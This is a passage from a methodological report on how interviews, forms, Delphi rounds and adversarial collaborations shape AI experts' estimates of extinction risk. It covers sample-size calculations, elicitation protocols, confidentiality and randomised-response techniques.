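Group discussions seem likely to change estimates more than one interviewer can, because members hear many arguments and see many other estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants time and a reason to change their minds. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams, and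 superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments with each other only in the later stages.

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that participants' beliefs hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI. At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

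Several participants later blamed the format. By the time the two groups met, they had been forecasting for months and no longer had to post comments. One participant thought written comment threads were poorly suited to such a complicated argument, and another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. Fatigue also affected who stayed, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People willing to argue about extinction for four months are probably more attached to their views than most. If so, the tournament understates how much an ordinary researcher's estimates would change.

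The participants most worried about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. After months of discussion, some of them may still have thought their forecasts were closer to the group's than they really were.

It isn't clear which side should have changed its estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individuals' accuracy on such questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. It also found that the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. An organiser can get that benefit by combining the forecasts, without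 anyone changing their mind. It is unknown whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute then had a smaller group debate more directly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together on the question that divides them. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who thought the risk from AI was very low, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who thought it was high. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds about the longer-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

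| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. The debate may have had little to do with this. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

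Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Eight weeks of debate didn't shift either starting point. Changing the question narrowed the gap much more than the debate had. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as a collapse in population or human wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

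Scientists in other fields also tend to keep their positions after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had collaborated this way whether they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could at least design studies to test their disagreement, whereas nobody can run an experiment on human extinction.

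### The Delphi method

Delphi studies try to get the benefits of a group discussion without putting people in a room together. The name goes back to the early Cold War, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early application to expert judgement in 1963. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers collect the answers and reasons and remove the names.
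3. Every expert sees how the whole group answered and why, and can revise their own answers.
4. The organisers repeat the process for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle.

When experts share their estimates and reasons anonymously, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without knowing it, and nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. Sharing reasons also helps experts who differ only because they understood a question differently.

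Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran three rounds of a web survey between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert assessed up to 24 risks that they knew about, from discrimination to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

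If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe from AI by 2030, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Because the definitions of catastrophe differed so much, and the experts were different too, comparing these figures can't show whether the Delphi discussion raised or lowered anyone's estimate.

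The published results don't show whether discussion changed the experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues report the experts' final answers, but not how far the answers moved from one round to the next. They found consensus on many questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% on the median itself, though they give the second figure as 50% in their notes on the study's design. Without the first-round figures, it is unclear whether the discussion produced the consensus or the experts agreed from the start. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to find out.

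Two features of the design could have affected how much experts changed their estimates. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping them the easiest option. The feedback also included a language model's summaries of the experts' comments. In the published example, about AI pursuing its own goals, the summary starts with the experts who expect serious harm and mentions those who find the idea implausible only near the end. That summary may have reflected the comments fairly, but any slanted summary would have reached every expert, as if one interviewer with a fixed slant had interviewed them all.

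### Learning or conformity?

An expert who changes an estimate after hearing from a group may have learned something or may just want to avoid standing out. Anonymity weakens the pressure to conform, but a chart of everyone's answers still shows each expert how far their estimate is from the others.

Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their median is 5% and their average is 15.8%. They see each other's answers, and each moves halfway towards the median, giving 3%, 4%, 5%, 12.5% and 27.5%. The median is still 5%, but the average has fallen by about a third, to 10.4%, although nobody has offered a reason to think the risk is lower.

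Suppose instead that the experts hear a convincing argument that the danger is half as great as they thought. Their answers become 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 10% and 25%, and the median and the average halve. A shift in the median is therefore better evidence of a persuasive argument than a narrower range. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which can rise or fall when people merely drift towards the middle.

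However, the numbers alone can't prove conformity. An expert with little confidence in their own figure has good reason to move it towards the estimates of 200 well-informed people, because those estimates are evidence. This also counts as learning, even if the expert never reads the others' arguments.

Comments can help tell the two apart. Some experts in the Delphi study argued back after seeing the group's views. One compared makers of general-purpose AI to knife manufacturers and rejected other participants' claim that biased results come from the developers' choices. Another was surprised that more people hadn't rated the arts and recreation sector as highly vulnerable to toxic content. These two were not deferring to the majority, but Saeri and colleagues published only some of the comments, and experts who quietly moved their estimates to the middle had less reason to write one.

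The clearest evidence of how much experts rely on each other comes from the adversarial collaboration, where one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind by trusted people would suggest that they had learned something important, and only partly because of social pressure, but they couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, if 20 experts all follow the same few colleagues, a survey of them contains far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

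## How could a mode effect in AI risk estimates be measured?

The cleanest way to measure a mode effect is to randomly assign AI experts to an interview or a form, ask both groups the same question, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Baker and colleagues randomly assigned students, rather than experts, to modes. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers, but to different wordings of a question on the same web form. The pooled energy forecasts came from real experts, but those experts were not randomly assigned to modes. In 2014, Baker and colleagues called for elicitations with real experts, designed to avoid selection bias and capture the effect of mode.

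### Assigning experts after they agree to take part

Researchers should tell every invited expert that they might get either an interview or a form, have them all book a half-hour video slot, and randomly assign the mode only when the slot begins. If they instead emailed a random half of the list an invitation to an interview and the other half a link to a form, the two halves would be alike, but the people who replied might not be, because an hour's conversation and a ten-minute form put off different people.

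The organisers of the Jordanian survey that Yu and colleagues analysed did something similar. Interviewers visited the households in the telephone group for a five-minute survey, then phoned about a week later with most of the questions. The groups still differed slightly, with men making up 55% of phone respondents and 50% of face-to-face respondents, possibly because refusals differed between the modes.

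If people drop out after being assigned to a survey mode, the groups can stop being comparable. In the student experiment, more people dropped out of the online version than of the interview. Suppose that 15% of AI experts assigned to a form never finish it, that all of them would have put the risk at 1%, and that the rest average 17%. The full group would have averaged 14.6%, so dropout alone raises the form's average by 2.4 percentage points.

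*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* used university records to check whether people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, but no record holds the true probability of extinction. A researcher could instead recruit experts who gave an estimate in an earlier survey and, with their permission, use those estimates to check whether those who dropped out had given unusually low or high ones.

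The differences between the two modes also have to suit the study's purpose. Baker and colleagues used the strengths of each mode, so their interviewer could probe and discuss, while online students could take breaks and adjust their answers on a chart. That comparison helps an organiser choose between a typical interview and a typical form. To isolate the effect of the interviewer's presence, the interviewer would have to read out the form's exact words, show the same blank box on a shared screen, ask no follow-up questions, and make the same promise of confidentiality. A third group given an ordinary, probing interview would then show how much the probing adds to that effect.

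Interviewers also need to be assigned to experts at random. If experts choose their interviewer, or one interviewer takes all the calls from California, researchers can't separate the interviewer's influence from differences in the views of the experts each interviewer spoke to. Assigning interviewers at random within each time slot solves this, and would also allow a direct test of whether experts give higher estimates to an interviewer known to be worried about AI than to a known sceptic.

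### How many experts it would take

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary so much that a small experiment would miss any plausible mode effect. Among the 1,321 people who answered Grace and colleagues' general extinction question, the standard deviation (SD) was 23 percentage points. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%.

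To detect a difference of d points between the average answers in two modes, an experiment needs this many experts in each mode:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a difference of 5 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 529 / 25, or about 330 experts per mode. Detecting a difference of 3 points requires about 920.

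These figures depend on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction caused by an inability to control AI, the SD was 26 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 420 respondents per mode. With 39 interviews and 34 forms, as in the student experiment, a study could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more, almost as large as the researchers' average estimate of 16.2%.

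The formula also treats every interview as independent, but answers given to the same interviewer tend to resemble each other. If interviewers account for 2% of the variance, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 390 experts per mode with 20 interviewers, 490 with ten and 1,900 with four. With three, no number of experts is enough, because the differences between interviewers alone make the average too uncertain. The test comparing worried and sceptical interviewers would need about 490 experts per group, even with 20 interviewers in each group.

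Recruiting 660 AI researchers is possible but takes persistence. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, about 4,400 invitations would be enough, but reaching that rate took $50 payments, an advance announcement and at least four reminders. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also offered $50, for ten minutes' work, to 8,000 authors from three of the same conferences, and only 120 (1.5%) agreed. At that rate, the experiment would need about 44,000 invitations, more than twice the number of working addresses AI Impacts had.

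### Asking the same expert twice

An experiment can be much smaller if each expert answers both on a form and in an interview. The analysis then uses only the change in each person's answer, so the large differences between experts no longer matter. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the total number of experts needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD² × (1 − r) / d²

With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 5-point difference takes 7.84 × 2 × 529 × 0.2 / 25, or 67 people.

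Nobody seems to have published how consistently AI experts repeat their own estimates, so the correlation of 0.8 is a guess. It allows for a lot of inconsistency, with an SD of about 14.5 points for the change. Kauk found a correlation of only 0.54 between separate runs of the same language model, which had no memory of its earlier answer. This is weak evidence about people, because the models disagreed with each other much less than researchers do, which lowers the correlation. If the experts' correlation were 0.5, the experiment would need 166 people.

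| Design | Experts in total for a 5-point difference | For a 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert answers once, in one of two modes | 664 | 1,844 |
| Each expert answers in both modes, correlation 0.8 | 67 | 185 |
| Each expert answers in both modes, correlation 0.5 | 166 | 461 |
| Everyone fills in a form, then half have an interview and half repeat the form, correlation 0.8 | 266 | 738 |

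An expert who answers in both modes may remember typing 5% last week and repeat it to the interviewer to seem consistent, which would hide a mode effect. Waiting longer lets the memory fade but gives the expert more time to change their mind for good reasons. For example, someone who filled in a form in August 2026 and spoke to an interviewer in October might have changed their estimate because of news in September.

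Interviewing half of the experts before they fill in a form, and the other half after, balances out a steady drift in opinion but not a lasting effect of the interview. About half of the AI researchers Gates followed up with said the conversation had changed their beliefs, so a form they filled in afterwards would reflect the interview too.

The design in the table's bottom row avoids this by having everyone fill in the form first. One group then repeats the form, which shows how much answers change through repetition and the passage of time. The other group is interviewed, and any further change in its answers is due to the interview. Endres and colleagues' experiment on video interviews had no group that repeated the form. The design's total of 266 people is close to the size of the panel that Saeri and colleagues recruited for their Delphi study.

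Even this design measures an interviewer's effect only on people who have already given an estimate. The effect should be largest among researchers who have never been asked for one, but everyone in the experiment has been asked by the time they complete the first form. Only the larger experiment, in which each person answers once, can fairly test the effect on researchers who are new to the question.

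### When nobody assigned the modes

A simple comparison of podcast guests with web survey respondents would mix the mode effect with the differences between people who like to talk and people who don't, because each group agreed to its own mode. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical-trial researchers question experts, mentions a study that let experts choose between an in-person interview and an online version. A simple comparison of those two groups would have the same problem.

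Researchers usually weight the interviewed people to match the web respondents in age, employer and other characteristics, then treat any remaining gap in their answers as the mode effect. This works only if those characteristics account for everything that affects both the choice of mode and the answer. Tomova and colleagues warn that it fails when people's opinions influence which mode they choose, and that is likely with AI risk.

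In the earlier example, worried researchers put the risk at 30% and calm ones put it at 5%. The worried made up a fifth of the web survey, which averaged 10%, and half of the interview study, which averaged 17.5%. The analyst can't see who is worried but knows who has worked on AI safety, which is true of 80% of the worried researchers and 20% of the calm ones. Interviewees who have worked on safety average 25%, and the others average 10%. Weighting the interviewees to match the web survey, where 32% have worked on safety, gives an average of 0.32 × 25 + 0.68 × 10 = 14.8%. This removes only about a third of the gap, and the remaining 4.8 points look like a mode effect even though the mode didn't change anyone's answer.

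Vandenplas, Loosveldt and Vannieuwenhuyze (2016), in *Assessing the Use of Mode Preference as a Covariate*, added people's preferred mode to the characteristics used to match respondents. This seemed to explain better who answered on the web, but the matching scores became less closely related to the answers, and the estimated mode effects didn't always change as expected. For AI experts, the most useful characteristic would be how worried they were about AI before the survey invitation, which few studies record.

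Comparing people only within one mode can create false patterns, a problem epidemiologists call collider bias. Suppose that company researchers and academics hold the same range of views, but company researchers need permission for an interview and ask for it only if they are very worried. The interviews will then make company researchers seem more worried than academics.

Survey statisticians can measure the effect better by adding a second survey of the same population in which everyone gets the form. Suppose that in the first survey, where experts choose their mode, the 60% who choose the form average 10% and the 40% who choose an interview average 11%. The second survey averages 12%. If the two surveys reached the same mixture of people, those in the second survey who prefer interviews must have averaged 15% on the form, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. The interview therefore lowered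 their answers by 4 points, even though the interviewed group averaged one point higher than the form group in the first survey.

This method assumes that offering an interview doesn't change who takes part, which is doubtful for busy experts. It is also imprecise. With 1,000 experts in each survey and a standard deviation of 23, the margin of error on the mode effect is about 5 points, compared with 2 points in a randomised experiment of the same size.

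Tomova and colleagues favour using outside information. Ideally, some participants answer in both modes, and the analyst uses the difference to correct everyone else's answers. This needs no assumptions about why people answered in one mode or the other, but such studies are rare. An analyst can also take the size of a mode effect from a randomised experiment on other people, if it is reasonable to expect the same effect. The available substitutes for AI experts are members of the public and students, and neither group is very convincing.

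If none of this is possible, an analyst can still work out how large a mode effect would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If safety researchers average 30% in interviews and other AI researchers average 16% on a form, interviewers would have to have nearly doubled the safety researchers' average to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, so at least part of the gap probably comes from differences between the groups. This reasoning would not rule out a mode effect as the full explanation for a gap of three points.

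### Mean, median or share above 10%

A mode effect can be large in one summary statistic and not show up in another, because AI researchers' estimates cluster on round numbers and a minority are very high. In an invented sample of 100 researchers, 15 say 0%, 20 say 1%, 18 say 5%, 18 say 10%, 10 say 20%, 13 say 50%, 3 say 70% and 3 say 90%. The sample's mean (16.2%), median (5%), SD (about 23 points) and share giving at least 10% (47%) all match the answers to the general extinction question.

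| What an interviewer's presence changes | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The six people at 70% and 90% say 50% | 14.4% | 5% | 47% |
| Four of the people at 5% say 10% | 16.4% | 10% | 51% |
| All 15 people at 0% say 1% | 16.4% | 5% | 47% |
| Ten more people, who would have left the form blank, say 50% | 19.3% | 10% | 52% |

Something similar happened in real data between 2022 and 2023. The average probability that Grace and colleagues' respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

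The median is a poor choice for the main test because it can stay the same while many people change their answers, then double when four do. The mean includes everyone, but the 19 invented researchers who say 50% or more account for 70% of it, so it mostly depends on the answers of the most worried people. The share who say 10% or more isn't sensitive to a few extreme answers, but it misses every change that doesn't cross the 10% line. None of these measures would show much about people who think the risk is tiny. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which would make almost no difference to the mean or the median.

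The share is probably the best main measure because it is closest to what survey experiments on other opinions have measured. The typical five-point gap in Pew's experiment was a difference in the share of people giving a particular answer. In the table, a shift of about that size raises the mean by only 0.2 points, so an experiment with 330 experts per mode, designed to detect a 5-point difference in means, would almost certainly miss it. Detecting a rise in the share from 47% to 52% takes about 1,560 experts per mode, roughly the size of Pew's groups, and detecting a rise to 57% takes about 390. A realistic first experiment could therefore detect or rule out a large mode effect, but not one of typical size.

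The researchers should choose the main measure before they see the answers and publish that choice, as Grace and colleagues did with their 2023 analysis plan. Testing three measures and reporting whichever one shows a difference raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to as much as 14%. The researchers should still report the other two measures and the full distribution.

Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, criticise political scientists for paying little attention to uncertainty when they combine answers from experts who aren't equally well informed. This problem matters less in a randomised mode experiment, because each mode should get about the same mixture of well-informed and badly informed experts.

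AI timelines need a different measure because some people answer "never". Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years, and one such answer among 1,000 would add 100,000 years to the mean. To compare dates between surveys, they used a test that discards the highest and lowest answers, which would be a mistake for extinction risk, where the highest answers matter most. For timelines, a mode experiment could instead ask for the probability that AI will reach the defined level within ten years, which keeps every answer between 0% and 100%.

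## Which design choices reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

An affordable experiment would not detect a mode effect of typical size, so anyone who surveys AI experts has to choose a procedure without knowing how much bias it needs to remove. The two best precautions are cheap. Experts should type their estimates where the interviewer can't see them, and do so before anyone argues with them about AI. Nobody seems to have tested either precaution experimentally on AI risk estimates, so the evidence for them comes from surveys about drugs and sex and from experts' forecasts on other topics.

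### Typing the number while the interviewer waits

Survey organisations use computer-assisted self-interviewing for questions that embarrass people. An interviewer asks the ordinary questions aloud, then turns the laptop round for the sensitive ones. The respondent reads them on the screen, or hears them through headphones, and types answers that the interviewer can't see.

On a video call, the interviewer can send the expert a link to a short form and stay on the line. Health researchers already do something similar. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a project on treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in babies. The facilitator worked from a standard script while experts typed their estimates into an online tool. The experts then saw everyone's estimates without names, discussed them, and typed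 their own again.

An interviewer who stays nearby may do little harm. Gnambs and Kaspar found that people admitted more on computers than on paper, and that the gap was at least as wide when a supervisor stayed in the room. This can't show how much a supervisor holds people back in both formats, but it suggests that computers keep their advantage when one is present. They also cite an experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in which people's answers depended on whether they believed a person was watching, not on whether one was. So the interviewer should tell the expert that the form is private before sending the link.

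The evidence is limited to studies that could not identify respondents. Gnambs and Kaspar left out the others because earlier research suggested that the computer's advantage disappears in them. An expert whose estimate will be published under their name gains little from hiding it from the interviewer.

When experts type their answers privately, the interviewer also can't catch mistakes. In the student experiment by Baker and colleagues, people could answer in seconds, minutes or hours, and the interviewer read each answer back in slightly different terms so that they could correct it. The form now has to include a similar check. Someone who types 0.1 might mean 0.1% or 10%, so the form could reply that 0.1% is 1 chance in 1,000 and ask whether that is right.

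### The number before the arguments

In all the standard protocols for expert elicitation, experts give a private estimate before any discussion. These protocols include Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's Sheffield method, Roger Cooke's method, and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends the Sheffield and Cooke methods and the agency's own version of Delphi.

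| | Sheffield | Cooke | IDEA | EFSA's Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| Discussion of estimates | Yes, with a facilitator | No | Yes, with a facilitator | Written feedback only |
| Final figure | One the group agrees on | Average weighted by past accuracy | Average of second private estimates | Average of the last round |
| Usual setting | In person | In person | In person or remote | Remote |

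Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, explain that private first estimates protect against groupthink and deference to the group's most forceful member. In data collected with the IDEA protocol, experts stayed close to their first estimates and changed them only when they heard a good reason. Discussion usually improved the group's estimate.

The largest test of IDEA among these sources provides little evidence about the protocol's private first step, in which people write down their own figures. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight randomly formed groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later scored the forecasts. The pooled estimates almost always beat the individual ones, but averaging cancels out individual errors whether or not people write down their figures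 first.

The drawback is that experts stay close to their first figure even when it is wrong. An expert who thinks "extinction" includes the collapse of governments may enter 20%, learn the definition later, and lower the estimate only to 15%. The interviewer should therefore define the terms before the first estimate and leave any arguments about the risk until after it.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

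There is little evidence on which design choices reduce the bias. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare elicitation protocols and no study of how facilitators influence group discussions. They found only a handful of studies that compared remote elicitation with meetings. Most protocols recommend training experts to think in probabilities, but that advice comes from practice. The Medical Research Council's protocol for British health decisions has a somewhat firmer basis, since *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* combined a review of earlier guidelines with experiments.

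Cooke's method tests experts on questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and gives more weight in the average to those who do well. Hanea and colleagues report that this usually performs better than weighting all experts equally. A panel on AI timelines could use test questions about next year's AI systems. The method would help less with estimates of extinction risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

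Extinction is also a one-off event, and the protocols mostly deal with measurable quantities. For one-off events, Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities as well as the best estimate, to make experts consider how they could be wrong, and then using only the best estimate. They call this sensible but insufficiently tested.

Two pieces of advice from EFSA seem worth taking. It warns that experts may try to help by giving a cautious figure, higher than they believe, and tells organisers to ask for an honest one. A researcher who believes the risk is 3% may well say 10% to be on the safe side. EFSA also suggests comparing a 5% chance with drawing the one red ball from a bag that holds 19 blue ones. An expert who gives 5% for extinction but thinks drawing the red ball is much more likely should lower the estimate. EFSA's version offers imaginary rewards,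 which nobody could collect after extinction, but the comparison works without them.

EFSA allows one to two hours for training and at least a full day for a group to agree on an estimate of one quantity by the Sheffield method, with no more than six to eight experts in the room. It considers written training usually inadequate because experts are unlikely to read it carefully, and recommends a video conference instead. Training by video conference is feasible for a panel of 100 people but not for a survey of thousands.

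### Who asks, who argues and who pays

When Gates interviewed AI researchers, the same person presented the arguments for worrying about AI and asked whether those arguments had changed the researcher's mind. Giving those jobs to different people removes an obvious reason for the researcher to answer politely. The Sheffield method separates only some of the roles. Specialist advisers tell the group what they know but give no estimates, and a recorder fills in a form on a screen where the experts can correct it. But the facilitator still leads both the discussion and the questioning.

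A panel on AI risk could go further and have someone who has argued for neither side collect the numbers. This requires a second person, and if that person knows little about AI, they may not know how to answer when an expert asks whether a permanent AI dictatorship counts as extinction. The written definitions therefore have to cover such cases.

EFSA's elicitation teams typically have one or two elicitors, too few to average out bias in how one of them asks questions. Several interviewers with the same script, assigned to experts at random, would average it out better. The script limits improvisation, but it also makes conversations stiffer and means less help for an expert with an unusual question.

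The best number of interviewers depends on rho, the share of the variance in answers that comes from interviewers. Suppose training an interviewer takes 16 hours and each interview takes two hours of staff time. For a given budget, the average is most precise when each interviewer does this many interviews:

√[(16 / 2) × (1 − rho) / rho]

The most efficient workload is about 20 interviews per interviewer if rho, the share of variance in answers due to interviewers, is 0.02, and about 8 if it is 0.12. A panel of 100 experts would then need 5 interviewers in the first case and 13 in the second. Since nobody knows rho for AI risk estimates, ten is a reasonable compromise. Training ten interviewers would take 160 hours, and the interviews would take another 200.

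For contentious questions, EFSA recommends a neutral outside elicitor, and it wants the team to be independent of everyone involved if confidentiality matters. Neutral people are harder to find in AI than in food safety, because most people who know enough to write good questions about extinction also have a view on it. A university survey centre could ask the questions, and a worried researcher and a sceptic could write them together. The funder may also have an interest in the results. Saeri and colleagues disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their Delphi study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the data or the analysis. A bank has less obvious interest in whether experts say 5% or 20% than an AI company or a safety charity has. The drawback of using an outside organisation is that researchers may ignore an invitation from one they have never heard of.

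Experts can have conflicts of interest even when the sponsor is neutral. EFSA asks all participants to declare anything they stand to gain, including academics whose field benefits if the topic looks important, but declaring an interest doesn't disqualify anyone. It also warns that elicitation can't fix hidden conflicts that lead experts to answer strategically, and advises organisers to reconsider whom they select. Following that advice strictly would exclude AI company employees from an AI panel. It seems better to include them and report their estimates separately.

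### Promises about names

In EFSA's workshops, each expert has a card with their own name and a label such as "Expert A", and the record uses only the label. Organisers should call this confidentiality, not anonymity, because everyone in the room knows who said what, even though readers can't tell.

Respondents care about who will see their answers. Gnambs and Kaspar describe evidence that people consider paper and computer questionnaires equally anonymous but the computer more private. An AI researcher told that "responses are anonymous" may still wonder whether their employer or the study's funder will see their answers. A plain promise would be: "Two people at the university can link your answer to your name. They will delete the link on 1 March. Your employer and our funder will never see it." The promise should be short, because Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz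 reported in 1992 that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part.

Saeri and colleagues show that a panel can credit its experts publicly without attaching names to their answers. Many of the experts are co-authors, others are named in the acknowledgements, and some chose to stay unnamed. The risk is that a reader can use the list of participants to guess who wrote a distinctive comment.

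Full anonymity has greater drawbacks, because organisers who don't know who answered can't send reminders only to those who haven't, ask follow-up questions, or easily pay people. They can still match an expert's first and second estimates if the expert labels both with a private code.

### Hiding each answer behind chance

Indirect questioning protects experts who don't trust a promise of confidentiality. One form is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Suppose a panel wants to know what share of experts put the risk above 10%. Each expert privately uses a device that selects the statement "my estimate is above 10%" with probability 0.75 and "my estimate is 10% or lower" with probability 0.25. The expert says only "true" or "false", and the interviewer never learns which statement the device selected.

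Researchers should not control the randomizing device. Experts could use their mother's birthday, for example, and respond to the second statement if she was born between January and March, as about a quarter of people are.

If the true share above 10% is 40%, the expected share who say "true" is

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45

The researchers observe the 45% and work backwards to the share above 10%:

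(0.45 − 0.25) / (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.40

The device protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. With 300 experts and a direct question, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points. With the device, it is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 300) / 0.5, or 5.7 points. The margin of error grows from about 6 points to about 11.

| Chance that the device selects "above 10%" | Standard error, 300 experts | Chance that someone who says "true" is above 10% | Experts needed to match the direct question |
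|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 2.8 points | 100% | 300 |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 86% | 480 |
| 75% | 5.7 points | 67% | 1,240 |
| 60% | 14.4 points | 50% | 7,800 |

With 300 experts and a design probability of 0.75, randomised response gives a smaller typical error than the direct question only if direct answers misstate the share by more than about 5 points. That is roughly the typical gap between phone and web in Pew's experiment, so randomised response would be about as accurate as the direct question, even if everyone followed the instructions.

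Randomized response uses chance, such as a coin flip, to hide what any one person's answer means. Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann tested versions of it on computers in 2011 and found that respondents trusted it little and often gave a false "no". AI researchers might trust it more because they could check the arithmetic themselves. But the technique yields only the share of experts whose estimates are above one threshold, so it can't produce a median or show whether a particular expert has changed their mind. Repeating it at several thresholds reveals more about each person.

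A list experiment hides each expert's answer in a count. Half the experts see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers for a conference this year", and report how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I put the risk of extinction above 10%". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the fifth statement. Coutts and Jann found that this method worked better than randomised response.

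A list experiment works poorly with a small panel, because the harmless statements add noise and only half the experts see the sensitive one. Suppose the sensitive statement is true of 40% of experts, and each of the four harmless statements is true of half, independently of the others. The counts then have a variance of 1 in the group that sees only the harmless statements and 1.24 in the other. With 150 experts in each group, the standard error is √(2.24 / 150), or about 12 percentage points, so the estimate could easily come out as 20% or 60%. Matching the precision of asking all 300 experts directly would take about 5,600 experts. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true together reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The method also doesn't protect an expert for whom all five statements are true, because a count of five reveals the answer.

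### When the remedies conflict

Anonymity lets people be frank but also careless, and EFSA notes that in a remote Delphi study nobody knows how much time or care the experts took. Without an interviewer, experts also lose help with misunderstood questions and overconfidence.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability suggests a way to reconcile these aims. People think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and that cares more about how they reached their answer than what it is. Experts could therefore be accountable for their reasoning while keeping their estimates private. The same finding also favours interviewers who have never publicly stated their views on AI risk.

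Having experts type their estimates privately during an interview is an imperfect compromise, because an expert who spends 20 minutes explaining why catastrophe is nearly inevitable has more or less revealed the number. The expert should type it before giving any reasons.

It is unclear whether an interviewer's challenge reduces overconfidence. Nemet and colleagues found wider ranges in person, but Baker's students gave equally narrow ones either way. Asking experts why the risk could be higher than their figure, and then why it could be lower, takes five minutes and doesn't hint at a preferred answer.

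A panel also has to choose between seeking consensus and faithfully recording disagreement. Marta Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Experts' disagreement about AI risk is an important finding, so a panel should let them discuss the question but not ask them to settle on one number.

### A procedure for an AI risk panel

For about 100 experts, the following steps keep most of an interviewer's help while hiding the number from the interviewer.

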